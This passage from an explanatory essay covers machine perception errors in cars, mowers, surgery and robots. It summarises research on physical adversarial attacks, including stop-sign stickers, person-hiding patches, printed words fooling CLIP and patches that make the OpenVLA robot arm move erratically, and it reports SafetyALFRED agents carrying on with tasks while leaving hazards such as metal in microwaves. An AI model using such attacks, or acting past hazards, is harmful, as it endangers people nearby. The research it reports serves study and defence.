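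Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Mission Local, blamed KitKat's death on a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She also said that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory". That is too sweeping, because tracking is a form of memory and the Cruise car had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute. But her point about object permanence is plausible in this case. Even software that labeled cats perfectly would not have saved KitKat unless it also kept track of the fact that a cat had gone under the car and not come out.

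The woman was another clue. The car apparently treated her as someone it must not hit, then treated the road as clear once she left. Matthew Wansley, a law professor interviewed by the New York Times, thought the software probably could not recognize that someone crouching and looking under the car might mean trouble. If so, it correctly identified her as a person but misinterpreted what she was doing.

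### A perception error or a choice about who counts

A mower that classifies everything as "obstacle" or "no obstacle" has no correct label for a hedgehog, just as a classifier without a dog label has none for a dog. Leaving the animal out looks more like a choice than an error, because somebody decided which things the machine would distinguish and which test dummies it had to stop for before it went on sale.

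A machine's blind spots alone are poor evidence of its makers' values. Some mowers also failed to detect a crawling child's foot, and nobody supposes that their makers had decided children do not count. Small, low and soft things are hard to detect by bumping into them, and a company can fail to protect someone it cares about. How the makers responded once they learned of the danger is better evidence. Before anyone had tested mowers on hedgehogs, a manufacturer could say that it did not know about the danger. That excuse has been weak since 2021, particularly for makers of models that did serious damage while competing models did none.

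A needless detour leaves one tuft of grass uncut. If a dead hedgehog is only 100 times as bad as that, the cost threshold from the first section is 1/101, so the mower should turn away whenever the chance of an animal ahead is above about 1%. A maker doesn't have to value hedgehogs very highly to decide that a mower should avoid them, so one who could detect them cheaply and didn't bother was giving them almost no weight.

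The trade-off is different for a car at speed. Braking hard for a cat can cause a collision from behind and injure people, so a designer might reasonably accept some risk to the cat that would be unacceptable for a child. The car needs a label for animals to make that distinction. Without one, it must treat the cat either like a person or like debris. This reasoning does not excuse a robotaxi standing at the kerb, where waiting a few more seconds would have barely inconvenienced the passengers.

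German night bans on robotic mowers are based on species protection, whereas night bans on vehicles and aircraft usually exist to limit noise, according to the legal note *Nachtfahrverbote für Mähroboter* (2025). Hedgehogs are a specially protected species, and Munich's environment department reads the law as forbidding people to kill them with electrical devices, even by accident. On that reading, an owner whose mower kills a hedgehog has broken the law even if the mower could not detect it.

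A machine that responds to objects without classifying them doesn't need a list of animals, but people still have to choose its settings, and they do so with particular bodies in mind. The separation formula assumes a human walking speed. The force limits are based on human chests and faces, and the mower's bumper has to react to a human foot. A hedgehog weighing less than 200 grams falls below the mower's detection threshold.

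## Gallbladder surgery: cutting the wrong duct

Engineers can make a factory robot safe by keeping people away from it, but a surgical robot has to touch the patient and cut. Its safety depends on distinguishing the tissue it should cut from the tissue it should leave alone. Human surgeons sometimes confuse the two, and researchers have documented their errors much better than any machine's.

The best-known example comes from surgery to remove the gallbladder, a small sac that stores bile from the liver. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins the gallbladder to the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the intestine. That channel is called the common hepatic duct above the junction and the common bile duct below it. The surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct and the small artery that supplies the gallbladder, and leave the main channel intact. Surgeons usually operate laparoscopically,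 through small incisions, with long instruments and a camera. If they cut the main channel by mistake, the patient needs complex reconstructive surgery, and *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* notes that many such patients have lifelong health problems.

### What went wrong in 252 operations

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed 252 laparoscopic operations that had caused a major injury. They compared the surgeons' own notes with X-rays, records of later repairs and, in 22 cases, an unedited videotape. They asked whether each injury came from an error of perception, of knowledge and judgement, or of manual skill. They attributed 97% of the injuries to misperception and 3% to poor skill. Errors of knowledge and judgement contributed to some injuries but were never the main cause.

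In the paper, "misperception" means either cutting a duct after mistaking it for another, or damaging an unseen duct while believing it was a safe distance away. Only the first is a category error, but the two can be separated using the paper's figures.

| What happened | Share of injuries | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon took the common duct for the cystic duct and cut through it | 61% | wrong label |
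| Surgeon took the common duct for the cystic duct but noticed before cutting right through | 5% | wrong label |
| Surgeon took a right hepatic duct (a branch inside or near the liver) for the cystic duct | 6% | wrong label |
| Surgeon worked too close to a duct that was out of sight | 26% | wrong position |
| A cut in the cystic duct ran on into the common duct | 2% | slip of the hand |

About 72% of the injuries were therefore category errors. In most of them the mistake developed in much the same way:

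1. Connective tissue holds the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hides the cystic duct.
2. The surgeon pulls on the gallbladder. The common duct now stands out and seems to run straight into the gallbladder's base, which is what the surgeon expects the cystic duct to do. Pulling towards the patient's head instead of sideways lines the ducts up and strengthens the illusion.
3. The surgeon clears the tissue around the duct. Once free, the duct moves with the gallbladder, so it looks even more like the cystic duct.
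4. The surgeon clips the duct and cuts it.
5. The surgeon carries on up the wrong side of the common duct, and often takes the artery to the right side of the liver for the gallbladder's artery and cuts that as well.

Surgeons rarely made this mistake in open surgery. Way and colleagues think this is mainly because surgeons can feel the shape of a gallbladder with their fingers through the tissue covering it. Laparoscopic surgeons lose most of that information and rely almost entirely on a flat picture.

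### Why surgeons don't notice

In 75% of the cases the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised only 15 of the 252 injuries early enough to limit the damage.

There were usually clues to the mistake. On every videotape of a severed common duct, a viewer could follow the duct down behind the first part of the intestine, where the cystic duct does not go. Sometimes the clips were too short to reach across the duct. In 88 cases the surgeon noticed an extra duct or a leak of bile, and in 33 of those explained it away, typically as an "accessory" duct, a harmless variation. Way and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement already made. Stewart and Way later examined the same tendency in 280 injuries in *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct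 Injuries*.

The best evidence that expectation affects what surgeons see comes from cholangiograms, in which the surgeon injects dye into the duct during the operation and takes an X-ray to see where the dye goes. Forty-three of the routine cholangiograms showed the injury, and surgeons read nine of them correctly. When surgeons ordered a cholangiogram because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because surgeons who suspected an injury probably had other signs to go on. The series also leaves out any patient whose routine cholangiogram prevented a major injury. But a gap between 21% and 94% is hard to explain without some effect of expectation.

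### Bad perception or a hasty cut?

The 97% figure partly reflects how Way and colleagues classified the cases. They counted any deliberate cut of the wrong duct as misperception, unless the surgeon had departed from the standard method or should not have been operating laparoscopically. Surgeons who cut after a quick look would be counted the same way as those who looked for a long time. The study also covers only operations that went wrong, so it can't show how many surgeons had the same illusion but checked further before cutting.

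The videotapes support the claim about skill. Each shows a different surgeon, and Way and colleagues judged that all of them were competent, dissected cleanly and caused little bleeding. Good technique made the injury worse because the surgeon neatly cleared and cut the wrong duct, just as good aim does more harm when a weapon targets a friendly aircraft.

The surgeons' goal was clearly sound. In about 13 cases, a surgeon began to cut into the common duct, identified it, usually from a cholangiogram, and stopped before cutting through it. These cases are close to a perfect-perception test with a human as the agent.

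### The critical view of safety

In the early 1990s the surgeon Steven Strasberg proposed a rule about when a surgeon may cut. Under the older "infundibular" technique, the surgeon looks for the place where the duct widens into the gallbladder, and that is just the appearance the illusion imitates. Strasberg's critical view of safety instead requires three things before the surgeon clips or cuts anything:

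- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver.
- The surgeon has separated the lowest third of the gallbladder from the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, can be seen entering the gallbladder.

The common duct doesn't enter the gallbladder, so it should fail this test however much it looks like the cystic duct from the front. The rule also rightly requires the surgeon to show that a duct is the cystic duct, rather than assume it is because nothing suggests otherwise. The Patriot crew in 2003, by contrast, took a missing friend-or-foe reply as grounds to fire.

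It also matters that the rule applies to every operation. Way and colleagues recommended a cholangiogram when the surgeon has difficulty or suspects unusual anatomy. This is sensible, but it depends on the surgeon having doubts, and the illusion is dangerous because it removes them.

The evidence that the critical view of safety prevents injuries is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Hugh (2008), in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*, wrote that the many suggested prevention methods had had little visible effect on published injury rates. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* puts the rate at 0.3 to 0.7%, three times that of open surgery, despite better training and instruments and the critical view. *Critical view of safety faster and safer technique during laparoscopic cholecystectomy?* cites large studies with a lower rate, about 0.23%, but describes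 it as static.

These figures are weaker evidence against the critical view than they seem, because surgeons often don't achieve it. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons achieved it in 31 of 97 operations in Yemen. SAGES (2025), an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, reports that surgeons using robots also vary in how well they follow the rule. The injury rate may therefore have stayed steady more because surgeons often don't obtain the view than because it fails to prevent injuries when they do.

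Comparing operations with and without the view doesn't show whether getting it prevents injuries either. Inflammation and scarring make the view harder to get and injury more likely, so the operations with the view would probably have had fewer injuries anyway. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but it would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.4% to 0.2%.

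Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, argue that surgeons should recognise when they can't get the critical view and know how to proceed without it. One option is to remove most of the gallbladder and leave the part nearest the ducts. The surgeon then stays away from the whole area and doesn't have to work out which duct is which, a little like a car that brakes for any occupied space without identifying what is in it.

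### A robot that clips and cuts

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot working without human control clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs. It succeeded on all eight, none of which had been used in its training. The robot did only the clipping and cutting. It did not find the duct and artery under the surrounding tissue or remove the gallbladder from the liver, though some coverage, including ZME Science's, described this as a full operation.

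The system has two parts, both trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five latest camera images and gives an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The task has 17 steps, and a person reloads the clips and changes the tools. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In over 5,000 of them, the person controlling the robot deliberately started from a bad position and then recovered.

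That training in recovery seems to have helped. In one video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier wrongly moves to clip both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. Those rates were good enough because the planner could usually revise a bad instruction three seconds later. But it can't undo a cut, so a 3% error rate would be far too high for the decision to close the scissors.

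The robot used the labels "left tube", which is typically the cystic duct, and "right tube", which is typically the artery. It clipped and cut both, so if it had confused them, it would still have clipped and cut the correct structures, but in the wrong order.

People had already done the hard part of the identification on the training organs. They dissected each gallbladder until they had the critical view of safety, which left two separate tubes in plain sight. They also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. The cystic duct ended in an opening, which they clamped to keep the bile in, so there was apparently no intact common duct for the robot to cut. If the team prepared the eight test organs in the same way, as seems likely, the robot had almost no chance to make the mistake that causes most injuries by surgeons.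 Its success is therefore very little evidence that it can recognise a bile duct, though it is good evidence of skill with clips and scissors.

Organs outside the body also don't bleed, move with the patient's breathing or become inflamed. The team did test the robot with red dye in place of blood, and it still performed well.

We can't learn much about rare errors from only eight trials. A robot that failed 31% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A robot would have to succeed about 1,000 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%, the low end of the range for surgeons in *When Critical View of Safety Fails*.

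### Live animals

By September 2026 a robot using a learned policy had removed the appendix from living rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during operations on four rabbits and trained the policy on 849 of those recordings. The robot then operated on four more rabbits, using an instrument that cuts tissue with electric current, and completed three of the four operations.

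A surgeon had to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached. The team had trained software to judge this from the video, but it failed with the endoscope they used in the live operations, a case of distribution shift. Training the policy first on recordings from rabbit cadavers also changed none of its decisions in the live animals, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from the pig gallbladder result.

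The current could flow only after five checks: the policy's signal had to exceed a threshold, the policy had to ask for current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and the operator had to allow it. These are sensible protections against a stray command, but only the operator could apply anything like the critical view. The other four checks do not test what tissue is between the jaws, so a policy that was consistently and confidently wrong about the tissue would pass them.

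Other work on live animals has mostly avoided irreversible acts. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes a robot that grasped and stretched the bowel of live pigs while a surgeon worked beside it. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing a pig's gallbladder. That operation did involve cutting, but surgeons controlled the robots remotely and identified the anatomy themselves.

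Researchers have begun to test identification more directly. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for surgical robot models, includes picking out a needle from similar-looking objects and clipping a specified stretch of a vessel that could plausibly be clipped in several places. A gallbladder version could include a common duct that looks like a cystic duct and count how often the robot leaves it uncut.

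### Navigation systems and unproven injuries

Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. But surgeons already use software that identifies what they are looking at or shows where their instruments are. Reuters collected complaints about such software from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and from lawsuits, in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News ran as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

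One 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program that analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures". This would be a category error, but the report does not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, says the report does not indicate a safety issue.

The more serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons the position of their instruments during sinus surgery. In the system's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the makers added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Surgeons who rely on such a display identify tissue partly by its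 location, so a wrong position could lead them to mistake the wall of an artery for the wall of a sinus.

None of this shows that the software caused an injury. The FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete, may count one incident several times and aren't enough on their own to determine blame. The increase could also reflect wider use of the device or more thorough reporting. Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued, but Reuters could not verify their claims. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

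One of the lawsuits also alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If that is true, and if the software did mislead the surgeon, the injury resulted partly from a decision about how much error to accept next to a major artery.

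## Altered signs and printed patches: errors caused on purpose

The errors described so far were accidental, but researchers have also caused such errors deliberately, by altering a real object so that a perception system misreads or misses it. They call the altered object a physical adversarial example. The best-known one is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers. A driver would take the stickers for vandalism and stop, but a classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit sign.

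### Why a small change can move a label

A classifier combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For example, a simplified classifier might score a picture as "stop sign" by adding up one contribution from each of 10,000 pixels. Suppose a barely visible change to a pixel shifts its contribution by 0.001. If every pixel is changed at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out. If somebody chooses every change to lower the score, it falls by 10. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave similarly. Dirt and scratches usually don't change the label, but a deliberate search can find changes that do.

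The search works because classifiers use evidence that people ignore. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the weakness to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label well but are brittle and mean nothing to a person. Suppose most photographs of cats share some faint texture. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use that texture, and an attacker can then add it to a picture of a dog to make the classifier label it a cat.

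To test this, they altered pictures until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels attached. A person looking at this training set would see dogs labelled as cats. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about the labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing the brittle features from the training data made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images.

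*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes this explanation, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use brittle features and only exploit the blind spots of one network. The disagreement matters in practice because an attacker who can't see inside a car's software has to hope that an attack on some other network will carry over. If both networks have learned the same brittle features, a change that fools one will often fool the other, but a blind spot may belong to one network alone.

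### Stickers on a stop sign

An altered sign has to fool a classifier repeatedly as a car approaches, while an altered photograph has to fool it only once. From 40 feet away, a sign looks an eighth as wide as it does from 5 feet and covers about 1/64 as many pixels, so fine detail that mattered up close is lost. Viewing the sign from an angle squeezes the pattern, and sun or shade changes its colours. The camera may not pick up very faint alterations at all.

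The attacker therefore looks for a single change that works across many views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set this up as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, they looked for the change δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + E[ J( f(x + δ), y* ) ]

Here x is a picture of the sign, f is the classifier and y* is the label the attacker wants. J is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's output gets closer to y*, and E averages that penalty over pictures taken from different distances and angles and in different light. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized. Without the average, the search would produce a change tuned to one photograph, which would probably stop working once the car had moved a few feet.

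Eykholt and colleagues trained one classifier on American road signs and another mainly on German ones. The first labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly, and the second 95.7%. The researchers then photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. They also filmed the signs with a phone while driving towards them at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

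With the black and white stickers, the American classifier gave the label "speed limit 45" in all 15 stationary positions and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from the car. The German classifier gave "speed limit 80" in 80% of the positions and 87.5% of the frames. Stickers arranged to look like graffiti had a lower success rate, 66.67%, in the stationary test.

The threshold from the first section implies that if running a stop sign is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, a car should stop whenever the probability of a stop sign is above about 1%. In 13 of the 15 positions, "stop" was the American classifier's second choice, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.31, so a planner that received the probabilities would have stopped in at least those 13. An attack can also make a classifier nearly certain of the wrong label. From 25 feet, the German classifier gave "speed limit 80" a probability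 of 0.99 and "stop" at most 0.0008, which is below the threshold.

No car acted on the labels in these tests, and the researchers had made the task fairly easy. They had full access to classifiers they had built, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one.

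Before a car's software can label a sign, it also has to find the sign in a street scene, which is a detector's job. The title of another 2017 paper states the objection: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to test classifiers, and that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector too.

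### A patch that hides a person

Stop signs look much alike, but people differ in build, clothing and posture, which makes it harder to find one alteration that works on all of them. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, looked for a printed patch about 40 cm square that would hide whoever held it from YOLOv2, a widely used detector.

For each part of a picture, YOLOv2 gives one score for whether any object is there and another for what kind of object it is. The researchers made patches that lowered one or both scores, and pasted them digitally onto photographs of pedestrians. The table shows how many people YOLOv2 still found with a patch added, out of those it had found without one.

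| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| random noise | 87.14% |
| lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| lowers both scores | 39.31% |
| lowers the "any object" score | 26.46% |

Trying to change the label was the least effective attack. One of the patches made to lower both scores looked like a teddy bear to the detector and to people. The most effective patch made the detector find nothing. That error is also more dangerous for someone standing near a robot, because a robot that brakes for any occupied space will still brake if it mistakes the person for a teddy bear, but not if it fails to detect them.

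The evidence that the printed patch works is thin. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and judged by eye that it worked quite well as long as it was held in the right place. They also found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### Why the attacks often fail on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. Readers could reasonably suppose that other cars were just as vulnerable.

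*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against the sign recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks reliably fooled certain functions, but attacks in general succeeded much less often than expected.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory for a while, even if later frames don't show it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent its detection in every frame, because a single correct detection is enough to store it, whereas faking a sign may take only one false detection.

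Suppose that a car takes 20 frames of a sign, that one detection is enough to store the sign in memory, and that the frames are independent. An attack that hides the sign in 84.8% of frames, the figure from the stop-sign study, would hide it in all 20 only about 4% of the time. A fake sign that the software detects in 10% of frames would get into memory about 88% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real difference is probably smaller, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found cases where the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by at least 93.8 percentage points. They also found that scoring an attack frame by frame could misjudge its effect on the whole system by about 50 points.

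Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and under that rule their stickers would easily have fooled it. An attack that changes the label in 84.8% of frames can therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how the software uses the labels.

The result is only partly reassuring. An attack that works one time in three would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so an attack that fails a few times in a row may still be dangerous. The software of a fast car also has far fewer chances to detect a hidden sign, because the car would cover the last 250 feet to the sign in less than 4 seconds at 45 mph, compared with 34 seconds at 5 mph.

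### A printed word in a robot's map

Memory keeps later errors from replacing a correct label, but it also preserves wrong labels. (Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite flaw, since it discarded a pedestrian's history whenever her label changed.) *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) shows how a remembered wrong label can cause problems for a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere.

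Their robot identified objects with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions. Because CLIP learned pictures and words together, writing in a picture can count as evidence of the thing it names, so a sticker with the word "cup" on it can pass for a cup. People can read the word, unlike the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but they don't confuse it with a cup.

The software scored how well each object matched the name of the target and accepted any score of 0.28 or higher. The right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and the wrong ones between 0.17 and 0.25, so the cut-off separated them. But a sticker with the target's name on it scored as high as the real object, so no cut-off could accept the object and reject the sticker.

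The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials. In 37 of those, it picked up the sticker itself, which is more a failure of the task than a danger. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife instead.

This attack changed a label, which the robot stored in a three-dimensional map of the room and did not check again. In several trials, the robot labelled the sticker, kept exploring for several seconds, and then came back to fetch the sticker using only the map.

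The robot's original classifier is not fooled by printed words. Iranmanesh and Liu made the robot vulnerable by adding CLIP, to represent the many newer systems that rely on similar models. They had first confirmed the weakness in an existing navigation agent that uses CLIP. The robot also performed so poorly that an owner would have had more to fear from its ordinary failures than from an attacker. In 1,199 trials without stickers, it completed the whole task in 10 and failed only at the last step in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu used those 59 trials as the test set.

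### Attacks on the movement itself

Many newer robots don't name objects before they act. They use vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with spoken or written instructions to produce a robot's movements (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026, *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*). Engineers train them on recordings of robots performing tasks. Some models divide each kind of movement, such as left to right, into 256 small steps and choose one, much as a classifier chooses a label.

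Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked one such model, OpenVLA, by placing a small colourful patch in the camera's view. They targeted the robot's movements rather than labels. OpenVLA chooses movements in small steps, so causing just any wrong choice was not enough, because a neighbouring step hardly differs from the correct one. They therefore looked for patches that pushed the movement as far as possible from the correct one, sent it in the wrong direction, or held it at a value they chose.

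In simulation, the robot failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With the most effective patches, it failed every task. The researchers placed the patches so that they didn't cover any objects or the robot, so a blocked camera view can't explain the failures. On a real robot arm, the attack succeeded in more than 43% of 100 trials, and the arm moved erratically, which could injure someone nearby.

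The model may still be making a category error. Some of the patches looked strikingly like the joints of a robot arm. Wang, Han and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the arm's appearance because it trained on a few kinds of robot seen from a few angles. If so, the patch may work because the model mistakes it for part of the robot and then misjudges where the arm is while steering it. This is a guess, but it would explain the resemblance.

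An attack can also make a robot freeze, whatever instruction it receives. FreezeVLA, which Li and colleagues described in 2025, does this with altered images. Freezing would be dangerous if the robot were helping somebody out of a bath.

### Defences and their limits

The most obvious defence is to use several types of sensor. A printed patch changes how a person looks to a camera but not the shape that lidar measures, so a car with both should still detect that something is there. This makes attacks harder but not impossible. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have made a 3D-printed object that fooled both cameras and lidar, and later a single object that attacked cameras, lidar and radar together. A 2026 attack used one garment to fool both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Extra sensors help less with signs, because lidar and radar pick up little of what is printed on them.

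Checking for consistency over time is easy and, judging by the commercial cars, effective against attacks that hide a sign. But a fake sign or a sticker can get into memory and stay there. Designers could require several detections before the system stores anything, but that would make real signs easier to hide. They have to decide which mistake is worse, as Patriot's designers did when they set the criteria for identifying a missile. For a stop sign the answer seems fairly clear, since stopping for a fake one is usually less dangerous than missing a real one. For a speed limit it depends on the number. Obeying a fake 80 sign, for example, is more dangerous than missing a real one.

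In adversarial training, engineers attack their own system and train it to label the altered examples correctly. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network trained not to rely on brittle features also loses some accuracy on ordinary images. A car meets far more ordinary signs than altered ones, so a small loss of accuracy on ordinary signs could do more harm than the training prevents. Li and colleagues report a finding that training a combined camera and lidar system against attacks on one sensor can also make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other.

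Certified defences prove that changes to the input below a certain size can't alter a classifier's result. One common method runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and picks the most common label. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of the copies "stop", and we can prove that no change below a certain size can shift more than 20% of the labels. "Stop" would then keep at least 75%, so no such change could alter the result. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as a bigger sticker. Li and colleagues name MMCert, from 2024, as the first certified defence for models that combine several kinds of input.

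Iranmanesh and Liu report that defences against printed words reduce errors but don't eliminate them. One defence switches off the parts of CLIP that carry information about writing, which would be a poor choice for a robot that has to read medicine bottles. Wang, Han and colleagues tried four existing defences against their patches, and most failed. They suggest using the robot arm's physical structure to work out where its joints must be, so that the robot can reject an image that implies an impossible position.

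A class-agnostic response avoids much of the problem for people, because a car that stops for any occupied space doesn't need the label "person". It doesn't help with stop signs, because any obstacle detector would register the empty road beyond the sign as clear, and the sign's meaning is the only reason to stop.

### The same machine with a different input

The crashes and the Patriot shootdown each happened once, with several things going wrong together, so it was hard to say what any one error had contributed. With an altered object, researchers can run the same machine with and without the alteration and keep everything else the same. Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had correctly labelled the clean sign from the same position. Iranmanesh and Liu tested only rooms in which the robot could fetch the right object when there was no sticker. These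 experiments reverse the perfect-perception test. The machine starts with a good enough view of the scene, the researchers spoil it, and the harmful behaviour appears. This is good evidence that a wrong label can be enough to cause harm without changing the machine's goal.

If a car stops at an ordinary stop sign but not at an altered one, that does not quite prove that its goal was sound. Goal misgeneralization also appears when the situation changes and the machine stays the same, so an agent with the wrong goal could behave well in one scene and badly in the next. The perfect-perception test can distinguish a perceptual error from a wrong goal, because a car with the right goal would stop at the altered sign once somebody told it that the sign was a stop sign.

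Iranmanesh and Liu's robot would be easy to test in this way, because an engineer could read and correct the label in its map, then watch where the robot goes. The planner fetches whatever is labeled as the target on the map, so with the label corrected, the robot would almost certainly leave the sticker alone.

In all these cases the attacker has a bad goal, which matters for blame, but the designers' choices matter too. A company that accepts one misread sign in a million is thinking of the signs that cars normally pass. An attacker can look for that one sign and put it up at a busy junction, where every car will pass it. The cost threshold has the same weakness, because it relies on probabilities that hold for ordinary scenes. A designer who knows this and still relies on a single camera has made a decision about risk, much as Uber did when it suppressed braking.

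OpenVLA is harder to judge because it has no label that an engineer could correct while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The patch may have corrupted the model's information about where things are, or it may have left that information intact and disrupted how the model turns it into movement. Removing the patch restores normal behaviour in either case, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the model and check whether it still represented the positions of the arm and the objects correctly while the arm was moving wrongly.

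## The SafetyALFRED experiment: missed hazards and ignored hazards in household agents

A household robot that turns on a microwave with a fork inside may have missed the fork, or it may have detected the fork and carried on. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in *SafetyALFRED* by giving agents the same hazardous scenes with and without a correct written description. Unlike the robot model in the patch attacks, these agents were language models that accept both pictures and text, so the researchers could correct an agent's view of a scene by adding text.

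### The kitchen tasks

The study uses 30 simulated kitchens from ALFRED, an older test of how well agents follow household instructions. The agent has to move, stack, wash, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues added six hazards: a metal or flammable object in the microwave; a phone, book or paper towel roll in the sink; a lit stove burner; an open fridge; an open cabinet; and an object lying on a dirty floor.

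SafetyALFRED tested eleven models, including nine open models from the Qwen and Gemma families and Google's Gemini 1.5-ER and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on only 100 examples because it was expensive to run. Much stronger models have come out since.

Each model did two jobs. As a safety judge, it had to say whether a scene from another agent's task contained a hazard and, if so, what it was. As the acting agent, it had to choose the next action. Its instructions were to deal with any hazard before continuing the task, and they included an example of handling a different kind of hazard. It succeeded if it chose the action that removed the hazard, such as taking the fork out of the microwave.

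The scenes came from recorded runs, and at every step the model received the correct history of actions, even if it had chosen differently earlier. Early mistakes therefore could not affect later steps or keep a model from reaching a hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues expect agents to do worse in real homes.

In both jobs, the model received either the image alone or the image plus simulator text listing the visible objects and their true states.

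### Recognising a hazard and removing it

The table gives average success rates for the two Gemini models and three of the larger open ones.

| Model | Recognised, image only | Recognised, with description | Removed, image only | Removed, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 92.5% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 41.5% | 77.9% | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
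| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 41.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

Every model recognised more hazards with the description, so poor perception was part of the problem. But even with the description, Gemini 2.5 Pro left four in ten hazards uncorrected, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B left nearly nine in ten.

The models mostly failed by continuing the task without removing the hazard. When they failed to clear the microwave, they next closed it or turned it on in 55% of cases. When they left a phone, book or paper towel roll in the sink, they turned on the tap in 39% of cases.

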